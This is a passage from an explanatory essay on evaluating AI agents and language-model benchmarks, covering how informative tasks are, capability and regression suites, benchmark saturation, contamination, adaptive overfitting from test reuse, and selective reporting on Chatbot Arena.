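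In principle, a team could estimate *a* for every task and keep the best ones, but this takes results from many agents, and the estimates can be fragile. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared two ways of calculating how informative a question is, one using a single best estimate of the question's properties and the other averaging over the uncertainty in them. For fairly weak models, the two methods' rankings of the questions had a correlation of only 0.28. For fairly strong models the correlation was −0.40, so questions ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. A product team with one agent and a hundred tasks will rarely have enough data to do better than looking at pass rates.

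### Equal averages with unequal information

The information formula applies to each task separately, but a suite's pass rate is an average over its tasks. Two suites with the same pass rate can therefore provide very different amounts of information.

Suppose the shop has two suites of 100 tasks. In the uniform suite, the agent has a 70% chance of passing each task. In the split suite, it has a 99.9% chance of passing each of 70 tasks and a 0.1% chance of passing each of the other 30. Its expected pass rate is about 70% on both. With a = 1, the uniform suite carries 21 units of information and the split suite almost none. A gain in ability that raises the pass rate on the uniform suite from 70% to 75% raises it on the split suite by about 0.02 percentage points.

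The usual error bar is the same for the uniform suite and the split suite. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from differences between tasks and a part from chance within each task. All the variance comes from chance within tasks in the uniform suite and from differences between tasks in the split suite. The total is 0.21 per task in both, so both pass rates have a standard error of 4.6 points.

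The within-task part is the average of p(1 − p), which is also the average information per task when a = 1. If a team reruns the uniform suite with an unchanged agent, the score will typically move by several points each time. On the split suite it will be 70% every time, because p(1 − p) is zero for every task. The score doesn't respond to small improvements for the same reason, so its stability doesn't make it more trustworthy.

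Most real suites lie between these extremes. In Miller's example, the chances of passing are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the average of p(1 − p) is one sixth. That is two thirds of what it would be if every task had a 50% chance of being passed.

A team can find out which kind of suite it has by running every task several times. With five trials per task, about 83 of the 100 tasks in the uniform suite would show a mixture of passes and failures, and none in the split suite would. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines a score called outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of passing the task. The score is 0.16 on the uniform suite and 1 on the split suite. Customers would prefer the consistent agent, since the shop could learn which requests it can't handle and send those to a person. But the team would prefer the suite with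 mixed results for measuring small changes to the agent.

Small, general improvements don't change the split suite's score, but the suite is still useful. Its 30 failures are a list of things to fix, and a big change, such as giving the agent a tool for refunding gift cards, might turn ten of them into passes at once.

### Poor reasons for a 70% score

The 30 tasks that the agent never passes may also be faulty. Anthropic says that with the strongest current models, a task that fails in all 100 trials is most often broken. It also defines saturation as the point where an agent passes every solvable task. If all 30 failures in the split suite are broken tasks, the suite is already saturated, and its 70% pass rate is no more informative than a 100% one.

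Benchmarks do contain faults on this scale. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After corrections, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original *τ-bench*, and used only the other 26, on which accuracy was considerably higher.

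A task can also work as intended but be hard for a reason that doesn't matter. The shop's team could lower its agent's score by hiding the order number in a twenty-page message, though no customer writes one. Passing would then depend mainly on the agent's ability to search long texts. In the logistic model's terms, the task may discriminate well, but for the wrong ability. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) lists a model's difficulty in passing tests as one sign that the tests are good, but says they should be as challenging as possible while still representing how users behave, a condition that the later advice about 70% leaves out.

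If a manager follows this advice by asking for a suite that scores 70%, the number becomes a target like any other. A team whose agent passes 95 of 100 tasks can reach it in an afternoon by adding 36 impossible tasks, since 95 out of 136 is just under 70%. The suite then looks more demanding but gives no more information about the agent. Husain and Shankar explain their advice in a way that rules out this reading, since they want tests that catch real problems, regardless of how those tests affect the score.

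### Users need an agent that works

When a team deliberately chooses difficult tasks, the pass rate doesn't measure how often customers get their refunds. A support agent can fail 30% of those tasks without getting 30% of customers' refunds wrong, an error rate nobody would want.

Tasks with middling pass rates can be poor predictors of an agent's score on a whole benchmark. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) adapted Ndzomga's idea by estimating that score from the fifth of the tasks on which other agents' pass rates were closest to 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the typical error was 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a random fifth. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set, it was 20.4 points, compared with 3.0. The middling tasks gave a better estimate than a random fifth on only two of the ten benchmarks.

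Ndzomga had also warned against reading the raw score on such a selection as a measure of overall performance. A single pass rate can't both measure overall performance and compare versions well. To estimate what share of its customers the agent serves correctly, the shop needs a random sample of real requests, most of which will be easy. It should concentrate on requests that the agent sometimes gets wrong if it wants to know whether Tuesday's version is better than Monday's.

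### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic's solution is to keep two kinds of suite. A capability suite measures what an agent can do, and should start with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate is low. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do everything it could before, and should have a pass rate near 100%. Teams should run both, because a change that raises the capability score can break something elsewhere. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, runs separate suites for quality and regressions.

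A regression suite with a 99% pass rate can still be useful for catching regressions, even though it might seem nearly worthless by the information formula. The formula describes small changes in general ability, which barely affect the pass rate on an easy task. A regression is often a sudden fault, such as a renamed field in the orders database that makes every partial refund fail. Tasks that always passed then always fail, even though the agent's ability hasn't changed.

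Suppose a faulty release lowers the pass rate by five points. By the same calculation as before, detecting a fall from 99% to 94% takes about 210 trials of each version, while detecting one from 70% to 65% takes about 1,370. The smaller standard error near 100% helps here because the drop no longer shrinks with it but is five points at either pass rate. The team can also see which tasks failed, and if a task fails three times in a row after passing fifty times in a row, that alone is strong evidence of a fault.

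As an agent improves, tasks "graduate", in Anthropic's word, from the capability suite to the regression suite. When the shop first asks its agent to refund an order paid for with two cards, the agent might succeed in one trial out of five. After some months of work it passes nearly every time, and the task moves to the regression suite, where it tests whether the agent can still do the job reliably rather than whether it can do it at all.

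Anthropic gives no threshold for graduation, but a single pass is clearly too little. If the team graduated a task as soon as it passed once, a task with a 70% chance of passing would usually get through. It would then fail in 30% of later runs, and each failure would look like a regression. If the team required ten passes in a row, such a task would get through less than 3% of the time.

Even sound regression tasks cause false alarms. If each of 100 tasks has a 99% chance of passing, at least one will fail in 63% of runs when nothing is wrong. It therefore makes sense to rerun a failed task a few times before blocking a release.

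Graduation has a side effect on the capability score. As easy tasks leave and harder ones replace them, the pass rate might stay around 70% for a year while the agent improves a great deal. Husain and Shankar accept that scores from different versions of a suite may not be comparable, and suggest following long-term progress with measures of the product itself, such as how many customers keep using it. Anthropic uses difficult tasks to look ahead as well. Its teams write some for features that current models can't yet support, so that when a new model arrives they can quickly see which have become possible. (How to choose and retire tasks as an agent improves, including by adapting the test to each agent, is a subject of its own.)

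### How the severity of a failure changes the acceptable rate

The pass rate an agent needs before release depends on which failures the team is willing to tolerate, so the team can't work it out from the 70% rule or the information formula. Traditional software tests are supposed to pass every time, but Husain wrote in 2024 that tests of a language model don't necessarily need to: "Your pass rate is a product decision".

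Suppose two versions of the shop's agent each pass 95 of 100 trials. One version's five failures are curt replies, and the other's are refunds paid to the wrong person. The shop might release the first but should certainly hold back the second. *AI Evals* suggests reporting one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for checks on problems the team can tolerate. In each group, a trial passes only if it passes every check. The version with curt replies would then score 100% on the blocking checks, and the version that misdirects refunds would score 95%.

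The severity of a failure also affects how long a check for it is worth keeping after the pass rate reaches 100%. Husain and Shankar compare two expensive model graders that no longer find any failures. One rates the general quality of answers, and they would retire it or run it about every two weeks. The other looks for disclosures of confidential information by a legal assistant, and they would run it before every release because missing even one disclosure would be so harmful. They would still try to make this check harder. They also advise teams to provoke an error at least once before writing a check for it. Otherwise, a score of 100% may mean only that the team imagined a failure that its product doesn't produce.

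*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and treats it as a hard constraint, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look excellent on average. On *τ-bench*, the most common safety violations were wrong charges and refunds. The reliability an agent needs also depends on how much freedom it has. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for drafting refunds that an employee approves, but unacceptable if it pays them on its own.

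Even a perfect score on an ordinary suite is weak evidence about the worst failures. After 100 trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. SIL 4, the strictest level of one industrial safety standard, requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 each time the system is called on. The shop would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that by testing alone. *AI Evals* recommends guardrails for clear-cut and serious errors. These are fast checks that run while the agent is working and can stop a bad action before it reaches the customer.

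## How benchmarks stop separating the best models

A product team can move a task to its regression suite once the agent always passes it, but most public benchmarks keep the same tasks for years so that scores stay comparable. As models improve, the best scores eventually become so close that their order depends largely on chance.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is for benchmarks to stop separating the best models. They collected published scores for 60 language-model benchmarks, gave each a saturation index, and looked for properties associated with a high index. The study appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

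### Saturation and stagnation

Under the study's definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and the best of them is close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the top scores are alike but not close to that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition leaves out human performance because good human baselines are often missing and a benchmark can still separate models long after they pass the human score.

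The difference matters when deciding whether to abandon a benchmark, because scores on a stagnated benchmark may still rise when better models arrive. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in model design.

Such recoveries were already common before the current generation of language models. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. In 460 of them the record rose steadily, in 378 it levelled off early, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat and then jumped. They list three possible reasons for a plateau: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. The shape of the curve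 alone can't show which reason applies, or whether a jump is still to come.

The ceiling itself is often unknown, because faulty tasks can put it somewhere below 100%.

### From five scores to a saturation index

The index uses the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, the fifth best, s₅, and the number of tasks, n. It comes from four steps:

effective sample size = √n

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

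R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The second step computes the usual standard error of a difference between two pass rates, but with √n in place of n. R is the gap between the first and fifth models' pass rates divided by that standard error. The index is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

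Suppose the best model scores 95% on 500 tasks and the fifth best scores 93%. The effective sample size is √500, or about 22. The standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0651)/22.4), or 7.1 percentage points. R is the 2-point gap divided by the standard error, or 0.28. The index is exp(−0.08), or about 0.92, which is very high. If the formula used all 500 tasks as the sample size, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points, R would rise to 1.33 and the index would drop to about 0.17, which would be low on the study's scale.

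So the conclusion about this benchmark depends on the square root, which Akhtar and colleagues chose to stop the index from depending too strongly on the size of the test set. Some reduction in the effective number of tasks is reasonable when tasks are related, but the square root makes the standard error 4.7 times larger for 500 tasks and 10 times larger for 10,000. Miller's correction for DROP made it only three times larger.

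With the square root, a 500-task benchmark in this range counts as highly saturated if the gap between first and fifth is less than about 4.2 points, although an ordinary significance test would detect a gap of 2.9 points. With the full sample size, the index instead indicates low saturation for gaps that could easily be chance, such as the 2-point gap in the example. The index is better for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster than for deciding whether two particular models differ.

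The study publishes the figures behind five of its cases, so readers can recalculate them with the full number of tasks. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, LiveBench is a regularly updated mixed test, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with √n | Index with n |
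|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Three of the five benchmarks are highly saturated according to the published index. With the full sample size, only LiveBench is highly saturated, and only barely. The order of the benchmarks changes less than their labels do, although MATH-500 and LiveBench move much further apart. A different choice of exponent could therefore substantially change the count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60.

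A second weakness of the index is that in practice it measures only clustering. The definition of saturation also requires scores near the ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling by the best score so far, which the best model always meets. LiveBench's best models scored about 79%, some 20 points below the best on MATH-500, yet LiveBench has the higher index. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe LiveBench as stagnated, so their count of saturated benchmarks includes some that don't meet their full definition.

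*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) used the same index to compare kinds of task. Mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks also had a high index, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that the best answer to a writing task depends partly on taste, which no model can work out from the prompt. That would make the plateau permanent, but a shared weakness in current models or a noisy grader would produce the same pattern.

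### What the saturated benchmarks had in common

To choose benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and enough leaderboard data. They found two more by searching highly cited papers, then added others to categories that had too few to compare, such as multilingual tests. A group of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, and a second person reviewed every record.

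The team expected benchmarks to saturate faster if they were public, English-only, synthetic, multiple-choice, or old and popular. They also tested whether benchmarks built from templates saturated faster.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, and the mean index was 0.51 in the younger group and 0.60 in the older one. This simple trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included the properties together, age and test-set size had the most consistent associations with the index.

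The result for benchmark size is hard to interpret because the formula for the index includes size. If the first and fifth models score 95% and 93%, the index is 0.92 with 500 tasks and 0.70 with 10,000, so a larger benchmark gets a lower index even if its scores are identical. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but the regression isn't independent evidence of this.

Most of the other expected differences disappeared or had another explanation. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Frequently cited benchmarks had higher indices until the team controlled for age. There was no meaningful difference between the 28 closed-format benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, and the 31 with open-ended answers, or between templated and non-templated benchmarks.

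Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older overall, and experts may write harder questions. Sixty benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of who wrote the tasks from the effects of so many other properties.

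### The weak evidence against private test sets

Surprisingly, keeping a test private made no detectable difference to whether it saturated. Akhtar and Reuel's slides list private test sets first among the things that do not prevent saturation, but the data can't support that claim because one version of the paper counts only four private benchmarks (another counts eight).

Because 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, a simple count would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing index values uses more of the data, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a large benefit from keeping a benchmark private.

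Keeping a test private keeps its answers out of training data, which protects the validity of the score, but it can't stop models from becoming good at the tasks. If five models all learn to solve a private set of algebra problems, their scores will converge even though none of them has seen the questions. So even if private tests saturate as fast as public ones, that wouldn't show that privacy is useless.

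The association with age also has two possible explanations. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed test brings the top scores closer together, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. But ordinary progress would also make a benchmark written to be hard for 2018 models easy by 2025, even if nobody had tuned a model against it. The study compares benchmarks of different ages at a single point in time, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't identify the cause. The leaderboards it uses also vary in how current and complete they are.

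### Mastery or skill at one benchmark

Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues call it neutral in itself and harmful only when it doesn't reflect mastery. Mastery removes a benchmark's ability to discriminate between models but leaves its validity intact, while optimising for that benchmark can remove both.

The most direct way to check whether a model has memorised a benchmark's questions or learned the skill is to test it on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. On the new set, GSM1k, some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to fall further, which suggests that their training data included the questions. The leading models showed little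 or no drop, and even the model families with the largest drops could still solve many of the new problems.

A drop in scores on new tasks is meaningful only if the new tasks are no harder than the old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) shows why. It tested models on newly released mathematics competitions and found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school contest. The best models still did very well on harder contests from 2025.

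By 2026 the project had retired its competition benchmarks because of saturation and contamination, and moved to questions from new research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, as one would expect if they reflect general ability. Yet all five models in the paper's main results scored 1 to 19 points lower on the October 2026 set of final-answer questions than on September's. A harder edition could explain a drop that all the models share, whereas a drop in only one model would point to that model's training. With only about 50 questions per edition, chance can also move a score by several points.

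Success on tests from a different source is further evidence of mastery. Dekoninck and colleagues use a language model to extract questions from papers, while human experts write the questions in FrontierMath. Across 28 models, scores on the extracted questions had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Tricks that work on only one of the two tests would tend to weaken that correlation, but it would remain high if every developer had inflated both scores to a similar degree. It is therefore better evidence for the ranking of models than for the level of their scores.

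*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for inflated scores across many benchmarks. It estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that developers had optimised for and once from other benchmarks. The first estimate was on average 0.12 units higher on the paper's ability scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against large, general inflation, but an average can hide a few benchmarks with serious problems.

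### Errors that remain near the ceiling

When researchers retire a benchmark at 95%, they often assume that models have mastered it and that bad questions explain the remaining 5%. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks, inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

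On most of the benchmarks, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. But the models also made real errors, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model answered every question correctly. Most models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", where "it" means the coffee. The models date from January 2025, and later ones may well pass, but the result shows that a plateau at 95% can hide mistakes on easy tasks.

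On GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty questions exceeded the reported error rates of leading models. The models must therefore have given the official answer to some questions that were ambiguous or wrong. They may have guessed what the question writer meant, or they may have memorised the official answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would help distinguish these explanations.

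Another test is to reword the questions. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models and six datasets. They asked each question in 24 ways, using paraphrases, different examples in the prompt, stray characters and similar changes, and measured how often a model gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this consistency. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, they scored 95–97% and were fully consistent on 81–94% of the reviews.

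The team takes this as a sign that saturated tasks are ready for real use. Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is automatic, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. The team allowed for this with a baseline in which every question has the same chance of success, and the models were far more consistent than that. But this baseline is too easy to beat, because a model can be perfectly consistent at any score, as the agent on the split suite was. Consistency also doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the question after a light rewording.

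The study gives a reason not to treat nearly equal scores as equal ability. Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored one point apart on BoolQ, a reading test, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

Even when every answer is correct, the way a model reached it can reveal differences. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated saturation by keeping only tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved. A language model then compared pairs of transcripts, all of them from successful trials, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how newer models would do on harder tasks. Across 16 models and four subjects, the predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. (That baseline gave every new model the average ability of the older ones,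 so any method that noticed general progress would have improved on it.)

In the science, coding and cybersecurity tasks, hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions much worse. The method also failed in some periods. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way. If two models score 100%, their transcripts may show which is better, but a new kind of model still needs testing on tasks it can fail.

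## Repeated tuning, selective reporting and competition for rank

A score on a fixed test can overstate a system's real ability even if no answers have leaked. Whenever developers use a result to decide what to do next, some information about the test's tasks passes into the system. After enough of these decisions, the system performs better on those tasks than on the work they are meant to represent. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

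### Twenty rounds on one development set

The online shop's team might split 200 refund tasks at random into a development set of 100, which it runs after every change, and a held-out set of 100, which it sets aside. The agent initially passes 60% of the tasks in each set. The team then tries twenty new instructions in the agent's prompt, one at a time, keeping each only if the development score goes up.

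In the worst case, none of the instructions has any general value. Each helps with some requests and hurts with others, so its net effect on any 100 tasks is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of, say, 2 points. About ten of the twenty will happen to raise the development score, by 1.6 points each on average. If these effects add up, the agent reaches 76% on the development set. On the held-out set, the same ten instructions are as likely to hurt as to help, so the expected score is still 60%.

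Real tuning usually mixes useful changes with lucky ones. If the development score had risen from 60% to 80% and the held-out score from 60% to 70%, the best estimate would be that half the development gain was real. The held-out set has to be large enough to reveal such a gap. With 100 tasks in each set, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the team would notice a gap of 16 points but could easily miss one of 5.

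Each keep-or-drop decision carries at most one bit of information about the development tasks. But twenty such decisions can lead to about a million different agents, and the team has used the same 100 tasks to choose among them.

An automatic prompt optimiser does the same thing faster. Typically, a language model proposes new instructions, and a program runs the suite, keeps the best version and repeats the process from there, perhaps hundreds of times overnight. If the model also reads the transcripts of failed trials, each round reveals far more than one bit of information about the suite. The model might then add a sentence about broken kettles that fixes one development task but helps no real customer.

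Teams can overfit a model grader in the same way when they refine its prompt. *AI Evals* recommends splitting the human-labelled examples into three parts: 10–20% that may appear in the prompt, 40–45% for refining it, and 40–45% for one final test.

### The best of 27 equal variants

A single round of testing is enough to produce an inflated score if the team tests many variants at once. Take 27 variants of the shop's agent, all with a true pass rate of 70%, whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 74%, although it is no better than the other 26. (In the shrinkage formula, variants that don't differ in quality have a slope of zero, so the winner's whole lead is luck.)

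This inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1 point for two to 3 points for ten, 5 points for a hundred and 6.5 points for a thousand. It depends only on errors that differ between variants. If all 27 variants run on the same unusually easy tasks, every score rises, but no variant gains a lead over the others.

Combining lucky changes inflates a score far more than keeping only the luckiest one. The twenty useless instructions raised the development score by 16 points because the team kept ten of them. If the team had tested each instruction separately and kept only the best, the expected gain would have been 3.7 points.

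### Why a held-out set wears out

A team that checks its held-out set every week and undoes any change that lowers the score has turned it into a second development set. In an extreme case, someone who knows nothing about a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions submits 500 sets of coin-flip answers and sees the score of each. The best set will score about 55%. If this person then keeps the 250 or so sets that scored above 50% and answers each question by majority vote among them, the combined answers will score roughly 65%, even though the person would still score about 50% on new questions.

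In the worst case, repeated submissions inflate scores on yes-or-no questions in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that this inflation can be much smaller when each question has many possible answers. They also noted little concrete evidence that test set reuse had caused serious overfitting in popular benchmarks of that kind.

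An analyst who checks each attribute against held-out data can overfit to that data, even though the check looks like good practice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* with random data, on which no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The analyst picked the attributes that best predicted the label in the training data, dropped any that failed to do so in the held-out data, and combined the rest. When the analyst started from 500 attributes, the classifier reached over 63% accuracy on both sets but only about 50% on fresh data.

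Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score and nothing else.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

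Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one record barely alters the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual held-out examples and can't fit a system to them. With a threshold of 4 points, the method prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 attributes that did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

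Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, where participants use each score to plan their next submission (*The ladder mechanism for ML competitions*). It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so submitting random guesses reveals very little. The original guarantee limits the leaderboard's error to the order of 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test examples. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved this to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. Ignoring constants, the bound falls from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points for 10,000 test examples, and from 12.6 to 8.3 for 500.

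Such guarantees are too weak for most product suites. Even if a team chose 100 comparisons in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's) would require about 2,600 tasks to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every score was within 4 points of its true value. A team with 100 held-out tasks does better to look at them rarely and replace them once they have guided several decisions.

### What fresh copies of old tests found

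Reusing test data seems to have done much less damage in machine learning than the worst case the theory describes. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which competitors see their scores on one part of the test data while a second, unseen part decides the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, despite repeated submissions.

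Another approach is to build a new test the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar did this in 2019 for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, and by 3 to 15 points on a new version of CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny pictures.

The pattern of results doesn't fit heavy overfitting. If developers had gradually tuned their models to the old pictures, part of each improvement would have disappeared on the new ones. The models kept nearly the same order, and a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. In a lecture with the same title as the paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*,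 Schmidt presents benchmarking as a source of reliable empirical knowledge.

The evidence from school mathematics is more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports drops of up to 8% on GSM1k, which were smaller than those on ImageNet but varied between models. Unlike a uniform drop, uneven drops can mean that a worse model had been ranked above a better one. The drops were also linked to memorised questions, which suggests contamination more than repeated tuning.

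Hardt helped develop the theory of test reuse and co-wrote the Kaggle study that found little overfitting from it. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet against statisticians' advice to lock them away, yet the field advanced. He argues that this happened because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. They retrained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

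Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as dependable. Developers train these models on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more on the kind of task being tested. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, though outsiders often can't do that with a closed model. Many rankings also combine scores from several benchmarks, and adding a weak model to such a comparison can change the order at the top. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summed up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

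### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Competition gives developers a reason to exploit the best-of-many effect. Reiter argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that vendors treat scores as marketing, because a good result raises a company's valuation and academic criticism of the result doesn't bring it back down.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompts. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Between January and March 2025, the study counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. (Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, and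 the paper discloses this.)

To see how much a provider could gain by choosing its best score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider can still use that noise to improve its rank by publishing only the higher score.

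The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. The paper reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replies that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and estimates the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for equally good variants gives a similar answer. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 ratings lies about 2.25 standard errors above the average, or about 14 points.

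Larger gains require variants that voters like to different degrees. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a bigger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. LMArena sees helping providers find their best model as a benefit of testing. Still, a provider that tests many variants has an advantage over an equally good one that submits a single model. LMArena says any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, but the study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

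LMArena's best argument is that new votes keep arriving after release, and those votes played no part in selecting the winner. A fixed benchmark has no such correction. For providers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. If the site weights all votes equally, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 earlier ones would reduce an 11-point bias to just under 7 points.

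In an earlier reply, the site said it published scores only for models that providers released. Willison found this disappointing because a vendor could still test dozens of models and publish only the winner's score. Substitution was a separate problem. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was a version customised for human preference.

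The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules on substitution. Its April 2026 policy requires a provider to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. A provider can still test several models and release the one that scores highest. Arena also sells evaluations, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

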